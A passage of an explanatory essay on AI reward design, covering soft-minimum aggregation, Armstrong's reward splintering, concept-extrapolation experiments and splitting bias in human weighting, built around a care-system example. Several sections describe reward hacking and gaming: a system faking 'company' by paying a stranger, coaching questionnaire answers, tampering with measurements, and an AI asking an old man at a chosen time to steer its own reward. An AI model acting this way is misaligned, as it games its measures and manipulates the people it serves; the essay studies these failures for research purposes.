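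The results also depended on scale. When the researchers multiplied the alignment objective in Sokoban by ten, SFELLA's score rose from −10.29 to 10.92. When they multiplied it by 100 in the world with breakable bottles, SFELLA's score fell from 6.54 to −3.49, while the plain sum scored 6.05. A workshop version of the research, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, had reported a score of 11.06 for SFELLA in the unscaled Sokoban world, slightly above the threshold rule's score. It seems unwise to conclude much from one rule's score in one of these worlds.

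*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reports two further tests. In the first, the agents transformed each reward as it arrived instead of their estimates of future reward. SFELLA then lost its advantage with breakable bottles and did much worse than the threshold rule in Doors. In the second, the agents rounded their estimates before transforming them. Rounding the primary objective to the nearest 100 lowered SFELLA's score with breakable bottles to −40.38, while rounding to the nearest whole number did little harm. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that SFELLA learns well because it responds to small changes across the whole range, whereas a threshold does not.

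In a foraging task, Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with MORE, an earlier method that ranks outcomes as the soft minimum does. The two performed similarly when the agent had to balance food and drink. When the researchers added gold, which did not run down while the agent was elsewhere, the SFELLA agent collected more of it while giving up very little food and drink. At a score of 3, another small gain has 25% of its original weight under SFELLA but only 5% under the soft minimum, so MORE gave the agent little reason to improve anything that was already going well.

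Long lists of features may cause a different problem, called "decision paralysis" in the workshop version. With dozens of objectives, every action may score below zero on at least one of them, and an agent using a strict minimum would then prefer to do nothing. The researchers suggest that the agent ask a person when its rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan remains. This is sensible if people are available and know the answer, but an agent with enough features might ask constantly.

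None of these experiments tests whether a soft minimum prevents gaming. Smith and colleagues suggest that using several objectives, none of which can dominate, would put less pressure on each measure, as long as the measures are somewhat uncorrelated. They say this possibility motivated their work, but they leave testing it to others.

### The worst reward that fits the evidence

Liu and colleagues take a minimum over a different set, the true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy. They show that the worst case has a fairly simple formula. Let E be the average proxy reward of the new policy, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which grows as the new policy visits different situations from the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

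rE − √(1 − r²) · √(D − E²).

The first term weights the proxy reward by how much the proxy can be trusted. The second is a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour that grows as that trust falls. For example, suppose an ambitious policy has E = 1 and D = 2, while a modest one has E = 0.5 and D = 0.26. If r is 0.4, the modest policy has a guaranteed gain of 0.11, but the ambitious one could lose 0.52. If r is 0.9, the ambitious policy has the higher guaranteed gain, at 0.46 compared with 0.41.

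This result partly supports Armstrong's view. The method starts as a worst-case rule, but once it includes what the designer knows about the proxy, it becomes an ordinary objective with a penalty that depends on that knowledge. The method also avoids the unlimited sacrifices that his crude minimum allows, because the candidate rewards all have to fit the evidence to the same degree.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation r and the new policy stays within situations the reference policy sometimes visits. The designer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 in the traffic simulation to 0.9 for glucose control.

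In another test, the true reward used features that were absent during training. The general method lost very little, but the version that assumes a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage.

An older way to guard against errors in a single score, used in training language models from human feedback, is an ensemble of reward models. The designer trains several models to predict the same human judgements and combines their scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. Since all the models estimate the same quantity, at least one is wrong whenever two disagree about an answer. The comfort and company scores measure different features, so both may be right even when they disagree, because the man may be comfortable and lonely. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble therefore protects against overestimating one quantity, while taking the lowest feature score protects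 against neglecting part of what people want.

Liu and colleagues included a 2023 ensemble method in their language-model test. Its true reward was only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case return was lower than that of their own method. They conclude that ensembles alone aren't enough to prevent reward hacking, though their method had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained for worst-case return. They add that a designer can combine the approaches by building the proxy with better reward models and then optimising against the worst case. A designer with several features could similarly measure each one with an ensemble and combine them with a soft minimum, but errors shared by all of an ensemble's members would remain.

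## How a feature comes apart in new situations

When we combine several measures of company, we assume that they all estimate the same thing. In the old man's ordinary weeks, visits, conversation and not feeling lonely occur together, so nobody has to decide which of them "company" means. Armstrong's work on splintering is about what happens to a feature when such properties stop occurring together.

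### A bundle of correlated properties

Armstrong's main example in *Reward splintering for AI design* is happiness. Happy people usually feel that life is good, smile, say in surveys that they are happy, and have chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine acting in their brains. We also assume that anyone who is happy is a living being with a continuous identity. Armstrong compares happiness to the g factor, a measure of intelligence that psychologists define through the correlation between abilities at different mental tasks.

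These properties don't always occur together. Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. It is less clear whether "happy" applies to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, or to a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. Armstrong would apply the word to the person with amnesia and find another term for the program, but he treats both as judgement calls.

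The best place to draw such lines depends on what the word is for. Nationality matters much more than eye colour to a historian, and much less to a geneticist. The choice matters more when the word names a goal. Psychologists who decided that people with amnesia lack "true happiness" would change only a description, but an AI that maximises happiness under the same definition could freely sacrifice these people's happiness to its other goals.

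If company is a bundle of this kind, Steiner's point about rival definitions applies to it, and we can't use better instruments to decide which property a measure should follow. Even with perfect records of visits, conversation and loneliness, the care system could still have no agreed way to score a week in which the man talked all day to a chatbot and felt less lonely.

### Features and probabilities

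Model splintering happens when a model's features or concepts break down as an agent moves to a different model of the world. If the reward depends on those features, this is called reward splintering. Franklin and colleagues think model splintering is ubiquitous because features and concepts shift as the world changes.

In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of features, the range of situations in which the model works, and a probability distribution over the values of the features. The distribution lets an agent infer some features from others. For example, a simple model of a gas has pressure, volume and temperature as features, and the ideal gas law connects them under ordinary conditions. A better model adds a feature for how much space the molecules take up, which differs between gases. In the better model, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at standard temperature and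 pressure are different situations, though they are the same situation in the simple model.

An agent that adopts a better model has to rewrite its reward in terms of the new features. Suppose trainers reward an AI when a person clicks a button marked "happy", and everyone who clicks it in training also smiles. Let c be 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise. Then

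R = αc + (1 − α)s

fits all the training data for any number α. If α is 1, the reward is for clicks, and if α is 0, it is for smiles. If α is 2, the reward is 2c − s, which penalises smiling and still fits perfectly. (Armstrong's contentious goal 2U − V has the same form.)

The new model splinters the reward if at least two simple ways of rewriting it fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. They must be simple because a rule that fits the data and disagrees elsewhere can always be contrived, such as one that rewards every happy click except those of one named person.

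Armstrong adds that the AI should compare its current model with the original training data, not just with its previous model. Suppose it adopted clicks as its reward before it had a feature for smiles. When it later starts to notice smiles, its click reward carries over with no sign of a problem. It would have to return to the training data to find that smiles had fitted equally well.

One commenter objects that Armstrong's model combines two different problems. In the first, the inputs change but the system's features don't. A classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs, for example, may sort animals by colour and then fail on a white cat. In the second, the system changes its own model. The commenter would reserve "splintering" for the second problem, since the two call for different precautions. Armstrong replies that a remedy for one may work for the other. Both problems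 have much the same result for someone relying on a feature measure.

A more serious weakness of the formal model is its generality. Armstrong said in his AXRP interview that he can easily construct toy worlds in which a concept extends well and others in which extending it is hopeless, because there are too many options and mistakes do too much harm. The model can describe how the feature "company" splits, but it can't predict whether people will find a good way to extend it. Armstrong considers that more of an experimental question than a theoretical one.

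### Clicks, smiles and laws

*Reward splintering for AI design* applies these ideas to an AI that talks to one person after another. After each conversation, the person clicks to say whether they are happy or disappointed with it.

Suppose the AI begins to detect whether people arrive in a good mood. It can now predict their clicks better, but it has no new evidence that its trainers reward anything other than clicks, so its interpretation of the reward stays the same.

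Next, the AI adds a feature for smiling, checks its data and finds that smiles and happy clicks almost always occurred together. The rewarded feature has split, since the trainers may have been rewarding clicks, smiles or some mixture. But Armstrong doesn't yet count the reward itself as splintered, because in all the AI's data, maximising one also maximises the other.

The reward splinters when the AI meets many people whose smiles and clicks don't match. Some smile but leave before they reach the survey, while others are bored and click "happy" at random. Armstrong calls this the central example of splintering.

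A reward can also become ambiguous when each of its features is still clearly defined. Suppose the AI is both a police officer and a social worker. In training, it was sometimes rewarded for a happy click and sometimes for enforcing the law, but no situation involved both. Now it has to decide whether to arrest somebody who would be much happier free. Adding the two features, taking their minimum, and always putting the law first all fit the training data. The ambiguity is in how to combine the features, so perfect measures of happiness and law enforcement wouldn't remove it.

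More knowledge can also bring the parts of a split reward back together. The AI might form a broader feature, such as its programmers' approval, and recognise that the programmers approve of both happy people and enforced laws. It could then decide about the arrest by working out what they would approve of. Armstrong calls this reconvergence. It resolves the conflict, but approval also needs a measure, and a measure of something so broad may well be easier to game than a count of clicks.

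In each of these cases, the AI hasn't altered the world it is learning about. Armstrong also considers correlations that the AI itself breaks. For example, "enforce the law" contains two features: what the law is and whether anyone enforces it. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. A powerful AI might be able to change it, perhaps by getting every law that is hard to enforce repealed. Armstrong suggests that an AI should treat this kind of splintering with extra caution.

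These are also the cases in which splintering and Goodhart's law are most alike. The old man's visits came with conversation until the care system had a reason to pay a stranger to sit in the next room. Past data alone would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had tried the policy that breaks the correlation.

### Measuring how far a reward has splintered

Armstrong proposes a measure based on what the AI could achieve, which avoids part of this problem. The AI lists candidate rewards and rates each by how closely it matches the labelled data and how simple it is. Let best(R) be the most reward R the AI expects to obtain if it pursues R alone. For two candidates with weights w₁ and w₂, the amount of splintering is

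w₁ · best(R₁) + w₂ · best(R₂) − best(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂).

The result is never negative, because a policy that maximises the mix can't give any candidate more than that candidate's own best. The mix can therefore at most equal the weighted sum of those bests. Suppose there are two candidates, each with a weight of one half, and the AI could get 10 from either by pursuing it alone. The mix can then score at most 10.

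| Best policies available | Best value of the mix | Splintering |
|---|---|---|
| One gives 10 on both rewards | 10 | 0 |
| One gives 7 on both | 7 | 3 |
| Each gives 10 on one reward and 0 on the other | 5 | 5 |

If splintering passes a threshold set by the designer, the AI treats its reward as seriously ambiguous. The threshold means little unless the designer also fixes the scale of the rewards, because doubling both rewards doubles the measured splintering.

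A result of 0 is reassuring only if the AI then maximises the mix. Suppose one policy scores 10 on both clicks and smiles, and another scores 10 on clicks and 0 on smiles. The measure is 0 because the first policy exists, but an AI that pursued clicks alone would have no reason to prefer the first policy to the second.

The weights can also hide a conflict. If the two candidates exclude each other but the AI gives one a weight of 0.99, the measure falls from 5 to 0.1, so an AI that is nearly certain of the wrong reward would detect almost no splintering. This is more worrying because Armstrong's ratings favour simple candidates, and he warns that proxies tend to be simpler than the ideal reward.

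The measure also detects only disagreement between candidates, so it misses errors they share. If the AI could pay people to smile and click "happy" while they were miserable, it could score 10 on both rewards, and the measure would be 0. Vetoes that fail together have the same weakness. A third candidate that tracked how people felt would expose the conflict, but only if the AI had thought of it.

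Armstrong has some hope that an AI would find the intended goal among those that could explain its training data. In the AXRP interview, he imagined an AI trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that its goal is to produce such videos. He said he strongly believes, but hasn't proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would also find a second hypothesis that fits almost as well, namely that the videos show real people and the goal is to make such people happy. It fits the data far better than a hypothesis about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

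### Caution and asking people

Armstrong proposes that an AI become more cautious as its reward splinters, for instance by maximising a smooth minimum of the candidate rewards. He argues that other cautious designs have a setting for how careful to be but no good way to tell when care is needed, and that splintering would provide one.

Being cautious about the candidates doesn't help where they all agree, and they may all leave out anything that never varied in training. An AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots, because its training examples included only humans. Armstrong's remedy is to penalise situations that would have been improbable in training, using the logarithm of their probability. He admits that the simple version is too strict to be useful. If time is one of the features, for example, every moment after training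 counts as abnormal. Designers could include robots in the training data as examples of what they don't want, or list features that may safely change, but each feature they add to that list gives the AI another way to go wrong.

Armstrong's other response is to have the AI ask people which candidate they meant. This should work as long as people know the answer and the AI can't predict it.

Asking people what a feature means starts to fail when the AI can predict their answers. Suppose the care system is unsure whether "company" means having somebody in the house or somebody to talk to. The old man will say he wants conversation if it asks in the morning, but that he just likes to have someone around if it asks in the evening, when he is tired. The system can score 10 on presence but only 4 on conversation, so an AI that optimizes its eventual score will ask in the evening, which lets it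 choose its own reward with the man's approval.

Armstrong suggests giving the AI examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, and having it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. The AI could also propose new examples and ask people to label them, though those requests would have to be honest too. This helps with leading questions, but it helps less in the old man's case, because asking him in the evening what he likes isn't obviously dishonest.

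Armstrong expects even this method to fail if the AI keeps growing in power and knowledge. The AI would eventually find questions that met every standard of honesty people had taught it but led to opposite rewards. It would also know that asking about honesty differently could have given it different standards. People would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to complete its values using its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution added at the end.

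A commenter on *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes separating the part of the AI that chooses questions from the part that pursues rewards, so that the two have different goals. This could remove the AI's reason for asking in the evening. But the man's answer would still depend on when the AI asked him, and the part that chooses questions would need some other way to decide which answer to trust.

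### Experiments on finding several features

Both responses require the AI to have the right candidates. Several experiments test whether a learner can find them when its labels fit more than one feature. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the extreme case, a complete spurious correlation, as a wrong rule agreeing with the true labels on every example. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that fitting the labels perfectly is then no evidence that a learner has found the intended feature.

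In the HappyFaces dataset, every labelled photograph shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The learner also receives unlabelled photographs, and in some of these the face and the word conflict. It must produce one classifier for faces and another for words, so that a person can later choose between them. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the test and reports results from Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong and Gorman have worked on concept extrapolation. The company's method scored 0.925 when the face and the word conflicted in only 10% of the unlabelled photographs, and it averaged 0.903 over conflict rates from 0% to 30%.

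These scores are less impressive than they look, since mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. A learner whose classifiers both relied on the word would also average 0.75 on the balanced test set, because it would classify all the words correctly but only half the faces. A commenter adds that a simple method could sort the photographs into four groups and build both classifiers from them. On this view, the benchmark tests clustering more than caution in unfamiliar situations.

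The designers also told the learner how many features to find. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong explained why that matters, using another image task in which one handwritten digit sits above another and the labelled examples contain either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a learner could classify every example correctly using the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled images pair zeros with ones, the whole digits are the features that no longer match. If the images instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features would matter.

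New situations help determine which features a concept splits into. This suggests that a designer can't list all the useful parts of company in advance.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tested a later method, ACE, on six datasets. ACE trains two classifiers on the same labels, finds the unlabelled cases on which they disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently about those. The designer has to set a minimum share of cases in which the features conflict.

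This minimum strongly affected the results when the labels fitted both features perfectly. With a minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true share was 10%, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when the true share was at least 50% and poorly when the share was lower. Daniels and colleagues could often estimate the right setting from the unlabelled data, but they knew the correct answers when they chose their rule for estimating it.

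They also ran an easier test with pictures of land birds and waterbirds. In the labelled pictures, most waterbirds appeared against water and most land birds against land, with a few exceptions. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each method classified correctly. The last column gives this percentage for the combination of bird and background that the method classified least accurately.

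| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, hardest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

With the higher minimum, ACE found both features fairly well, even though nobody had labelled the backgrounds. It still misclassified almost three in ten birds in the hardest combination.

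Another of their experiments is closer to gaming a feature. A model learns from trusted cases, where measurements of an outcome are always accurate, and then must recognise untrusted cases in which an agent has tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The score is the probability that the model ranks a real success above a faked one. ACE came within about 0.01 of the best method on one dataset and clearly beat the baseline methods on the other. The best method on both datasets, which looks for evidence of tampering, scored 0.985 and 0.961, but unlike ACE, it uses measurements from the untrusted cases.

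This suggests that a learner can sometimes separate a feature from its measure without being told which cases are fake. However, about 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted cases were already fake, so the learner had plenty of examples of cheating. A care system that had never hired a stranger would have none. The eventual goal of HappyFaces is to detect a split from a single image, or even from one that the AI only predicts, which is much closer to what the old man needs.

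Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone may not produce the intended feature, because the classifiers can also disagree over something irrelevant. Aligned AI partly funded the research, and the method has a patent pending, so independent tests would be valuable.

### A coin in a new place

The same approach has been tested once on an agent that acts. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. Many agents ran past it to the end of the level. Agents made this mistake less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

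In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. ACE compared what the agent saw there with its training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at two images, each scoring highly on one candidate, and picked the one that showed the real goal.

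| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Coin reward, after one human choice | 71.70% |

One answer from a person raised the agent's success rate by about six percentage points over averaging. The answer also led the agent to turn back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

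Armstrong and colleagues describe the challenge as solved, which seems too strong because their agent misses the coin in 28% of levels. They didn't test an agent that received the true reward in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many misses came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava. The candidates were also easy for a person to tell apart at a glance, but a pair of pictures might not show the difference between two accounts of company.

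### The 2026 programme

In August 2026, Armstrong set out a research programme on what he now calls value generalisation. It has three parts:

1. The AI recognises that it is in a new kind of situation, and that the difference matters to its values.
2. It works out which features to use when deciding what to do there.
3. It reaches a good decision, then repeats the process to criticise and improve that decision, with help from outside feedback.

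The experiments so far mostly concern the second part, and in them the designers usually supplied the unlabelled examples and the number of features. The third part is the least developed. Armstrong says the programme rests on his judgement that these problems belong together, and he expects early work on benchmarks to show whether he is right.

Armstrong distinguishes value generalisation from ordinary generalisation, in which an AI updates its features so that it can keep predicting and influencing the world. Scientists could drop vitalism, the idea of a special life force, once they had better explanations, but an AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because another feature predicts better. It has to find a successor to the concept, and Armstrong argues that unlimited observation wouldn't be enough to choose one, because the choice is partly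 moral. He also concedes that research on value generalisation would make AI systems more capable, while progress in capabilities probably wouldn't help them extend their values.

Under the programme, a candidate value that is suddenly very easy to optimise may be a Goodhart proxy. The care system could apply this warning sign to single features. If a unit of effort has always added 1 point to the company score and a new plan adds 100 for the same effort, the system should suspect that the score no longer measures what it did.

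The sign would sometimes give a false alarm. A hearing aid, for example, might make conversation much easier for the old man, which would be a real improvement. The sign would also miss small flaws. In the effort example, the system used a plain sum and put all its effort into faking company because faking had a 10% advantage, which is too small to count as suddenly very easy.

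## Splitting a feature into smaller features

If the old man's family found a stranger in the next room who was paid to sit there and raise his score for company, they would probably still measure company, but through narrower features, such as conversation, that the stranger doesn't provide. Re-splitting means doing this whenever a feature fails. Critics can reply that conversation needs a measure too, and that the system may find an easy way to raise that one.

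### From a failed feature to its parts

Re-splitting has four steps:

1. The designer detects that a feature and its measure have come apart, or that the feature has become ambiguous.
2. The designer replaces the feature with narrower ones.
3. People decide which of the narrower features carry the value.
4. The designer recombines them in a hierarchy, with one rule for the parts under each heading and another for the headings.

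The third step is the hardest, because past data can't determine the answer. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests first asking why people valued the feature. People value happiness as an inner state, so an AI should go by the feeling when smiles no longer match it. Similarly, if the old man's family wanted him to have visitors because visitors talk to him, then they value the conversation, and hours in the house are only evidence of it.

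If that doesn't settle the matter, Armstrong turns to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend one's preferences. They include consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual, conservatism and analogy with other values. If the man has begun to talk to a chatbot every evening, respect for the individual might mean accepting his own view of whether this counts as company, while analogy with other values might mean applying a stricter standard. When meta-preferences conflict, Armstrong would accept that several extensions are possible, take a conservative mix of them and not expect to learn anything more.

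One commenter describes handling such cases by letting features apply by degrees, so something new might match a desirable feature by 84% and an undesirable one by 52%. A cautious system would give the undesirable match extra weight and might reject the new thing. If people then approved that specific thing, it would fully match a new desirable feature that outweighed the others. This amounts to re-splitting features one case at a time. It works well for cases that people have judged, but the system might learn little about the next chatbot from the family's approval of one.

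Armstrong's 2026 programme requires an AI to find a successor for any failed feature that carries value, such as suffering, instead of dropping it the way scientists dropped vitalism. The successor can't be too simple, because Armstrong expects such features, including the definition of a sentient being, to become more complex over time.

This requirement is slightly too strong. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier work mentions honour, which people once valued under that name but has since split into several more specific ideas. People abandoned some of what honour used to require, such as fighting a duel over an insult, because they came to think duelling was wrong. A better predictive model would not have settled whether it was wrong.

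### Splitting company in two

In the effort example, where the care system has 10 units of effort to allocate, suppose the designer splits "company" into "time with others" and "being understood". The system can still fake "time with others" at 3 points per unit, but it can't fake "being understood". The true total is now the sum of four features.

Under a hard minimum, the system again keeps all the scores equal. If s is the common score, three features take s units each and faking takes s/3, so

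s + s + s + s/3 = 10, and s = 3.

All four scores are 3, and only time with others is truly 0. The table compares this result with those of the other rules.

| Rule | Score for time with others | True comfort, independence and being understood | True total | True total before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30 | 0 each | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 15 | 1.67 each | 5 | 4 |
| Soft minimum, b = 1 | 3.99 | 2.89 each | 8.67 | 8.26 |
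| Hard minimum | 3 | 3 each | 9 | 8.57 |

Splitting the company feature into smaller features doesn't help under a plain sum, because faking still scores three times as much as anything else. Under the other rules, the old man gets some real company for the first time, because part of it now has a measure that the system can't satisfy by faking.

This gain depends on finding a part that the system can't fake. If it could also fake the score for being understood at 3 points per unit, all four scores would be 3.75 under a hard minimum, but the man would again have no company and the true total would be 7.5. That is worse than the 8.57 before the split, because the system would spend effort on faking two scores instead of one.

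The gain also depends on how the designer combines the parts. Taking the minimum over the headings doesn't protect the parts under a heading if the designer adds them up. Suppose the designer adds the two parts into a company score, then takes the minimum of that score, comfort and independence. The system would raise the company score entirely by faking time with others, and the man would be back at 4.29 units of comfort, 4.29 of independence and no company.

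The example may be too pessimistic in treating the two parts as separate, because being understood usually takes time with another person. If each unit of effort put into real conversation raised both scores by 1, a system using the hard minimum would gain nothing by faking. It would put a third of its effort into conversation, and all four features would truly reach 3.33. A part that is hard to fake can therefore protect one that is easy to fake, if honest work on the first also raises the second. A system using a plain sum would still fake, because faking adds 3 points per unit of effort and conversation adds only 2.

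### Whether the splitting ever ends

Each smaller feature needs a measure, so the claim that Goodhart's law only moves to each feature applies to the smaller features as well as the original one. There are three possible answers to this regress, and they depend on very different assumptions.

The most hopeful answer is that the splitting ends at features that somebody can measure exactly. A commenter on Armstrong's work recommends something close to this: the designer would define the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and would keep these terms fixed as the system improved its model. This would prevent the reward from splintering. But a microphone's exact record of the sound level in the old man's kitchen is not an exact measure of company. For this answer to work, the measures must stay accurate under strong optimisation, and the measured features must together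 cover everything that people valued in the original one. A strong optimiser will tend to sacrifice anything they omit.

Physical quantities often meet the first requirement, but it is hard to think of a major part of a good life that meets both. If Steiner is right that people have no exact values, there may be no exact amount of company that the measured parts should add up to.

The second answer is that splitting never ends, but the remaining loss shrinks towards zero. Suppose each split gives a sound measure to half of the value that still lacked one. After five splits, only 3% of the value of company would lack a sound measure. A smaller fixed share would also shrink the loss towards zero, but more slowly. At 10% per split, it would take 22 splits to bring the remainder below a tenth.

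The aggregation rule must also keep the part that still fails from taking effort away from the others. Suppose each split of company leaves one part that the system can fake at 3 points per unit, and every part has its own score. Under a hard minimum, the loss in the effort example falls from 1.43 to 1 after one split, 0.77 after two and 0.63 after three. Under a plain sum, the loss is 10 however small that part is. People must also notice each failure and make the next split before the system has done too much damage.

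The third answer is that the splitting never ends and the loss doesn't shrink to zero, which can happen even if every split helps. Suppose the first split gives a sound measure to a quarter of the value, the second to a ninth of what is left, the third to a sixteenth of what then remains, and so on. However long the designer continues, at least half of the original value will lack a sound measure. The loss can also persist because one trick raises the scores of all the parts together, as when the care system coached the old man's answers to a questionnaire. Splitting company into ten questions on the same form would not prevent that coaching.

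The evidence from language models fits the third answer slightly better than the second. One round of splitting could have removed up to about a third of the verifier errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, but most of the other errors can occur with narrow criteria too, so further splitting might achieve much less. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody in that experiment split the criteria again and measured the loss after each round.

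Armstrong would deny that people need to know in advance how the regress ends. In his example, an industrial robot that sorts two kinds of object has to tell apart the objects it is likely to encounter, but doesn't need a definition that covers every possible object. He thinks that extending a moral model in a reasonable way a few times might be enough, and that people can avoid some hard questions. For example, nobody has to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody creates one.

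This reply is sensible when new situations arrive slowly and from outside, but weaker when the optimiser creates them, as the care system did when it hired the stranger. Each narrower score may lead the system to create another new situation.

### How the cut changes the result

How a designer divides features can change what the system does, even if every measure is accurate. Suppose comfort, company and independence have the same score. A small rise in any one of them raises the soft minimum by a third as much, so each has a weight of 1/3. If the designer splits company into two parts, each with that same score, all four features have a weight of 1/4. Company's total weight has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, although the man's life and his family's values haven't changed.

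The designer can avoid this by giving company its own soft minimum, and by averaging the terms inside the logarithm instead of adding them. If t is the score for time with others and u is the score for being understood, the company score is

−(1/b) log(½exp(−bt) + ½exp(−bu)).

The designer then puts this score into the ordinary soft minimum with comfort and independence. When the scores are equal, company keeps its weight of 1/3, and each of its two parts has 1/6. Without the averaging, the nested soft minimum is identical to a soft minimum over all four scores.

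This method keeps most of the benefit of splitting. In the effort example with b = 1, the old man gets 3.17 units each of comfort and independence and 2.47 units of being understood. His true total is 8.81, compared with 8.67 under the soft minimum over four separate scores.

The square-root total depends on the split in a different way. Four units of company count as √4, or 2. If the designer splits them into two equal parts, they count as √2 + √2, or about 2.83, and if the designer splits them into four, they count as 4. A system that can't fake anything would therefore put a third of its effort into company before the split into two parts and half afterwards. With logarithms, the same four units count as 1.39 whether they are whole or split into two, but as 0 when split into four.

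A plain sum avoids the problem, since 4 is the same as 2 + 2. Among rules that apply the same continuous function to every score and add the results, only a plain sum or a multiple of it gives the same total however the designer divides a feature. But a plain sum also lets the system put all its effort into one gamed score. The designer could instead add the parts of company before taking the square root, so that dividing the feature would make no difference. The system would then raise company only by faking time with others, however, and the true total would return to 4.

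### The splitting bias

People's own judgements also depend on how features are split. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, using value trees, the hierarchies that decision analysts use to divide objectives into attributes. Subjects weighted the attributes in trees that had three objectives and three to six attributes in all. They gave significantly more weight to the parts of a tree that had more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker with those that inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that attributes stand out more and come to mind more easily when they are described in detail.

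*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports average weights from a later experiment with two objectives. When neither objective was split, the first had a weight of 0.53 and the second 0.47. Splitting the first into two parts and the second into four reversed their order, with weights of 0.36 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

These averages hide large differences between people. One subject in the same experiment gave the second objective a weight of 0.77 when it was whole and 0.79 when it was in four parts, which is hardly a bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue against inferring individual bias from group averages, because averages tend towards equal weights. If all six parts had equal weights, an objective with four of them would get about 0.67, close to the 0.64 in the experiment.

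Individuals nevertheless showed the bias. Pöyhönen reports that their weights changed too, but that splitting an objective could lower its weight as well as raise it. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* explains this partly by people giving numbers that mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how much more one matters than another, and partly by analysts scaling the weights to add up to 1.

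For example, suppose a daughter ranks company, comfort and independence in her father's life, giving 10 points to the least important, 20 to the next and 30 to the most important. If company comes last, it gets 10 of the 60 points, or 17%. If she then splits company into two features, the fourth feature brings 40 more points and the total becomes 100. If the two parts of company rank last, they get 10 and 20 points, so company rises to 30%. But if company originally came first, it had 50%. Each of its parts may still matter less than comfort or independence, and company would then fall to 30%.

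Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer another explanation. They suppose that people start by giving every attribute in a group the same weight, then adjust too little towards the weights they believe are right. Someone who believes company deserves a third of the weight would start with a quarter for each of its two parts. If they moved each part only halfway to the correct figure of a sixth, company would end up with about 42% in total. Jacobi and Hobbs use this idea to build a model that estimates and corrects the bias.

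Training helps some people avoid giving an objective more weight just because it is split into more parts. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested such instruction in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents did not. The total weight the residents gave to an objective grew in proportion to its number of parts. This is worrying for anyone who wants to take an AI's values from ordinary people, because the residents had to live with the decision.

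An analyst can also ask people to weight the headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. If company gets 0.3 and being understood gets 0.6 of that, its final weight is 0.18. Some analysts hide the parts until people have weighted the headings. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, most of which divided weights this way, and found what they call an asymmetry bias. In 71% of 103 sets of weights where the headings had different numbers of parts, the parts under the heading with the fewest had a higher average weight than those under the heading with the most.

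Their explanation is that people don't allow for how much a heading contains. Suppose one heading has two parts, another has five, and all seven parts are equally important. Each part should get a weight of 1/7, so the second heading needs 2.5 times the weight of the first. People who give the headings similar weights will undervalue all five parts of the second. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how well the recorded weights matched people's true preferences, so some of the 71% may have been deliberate.

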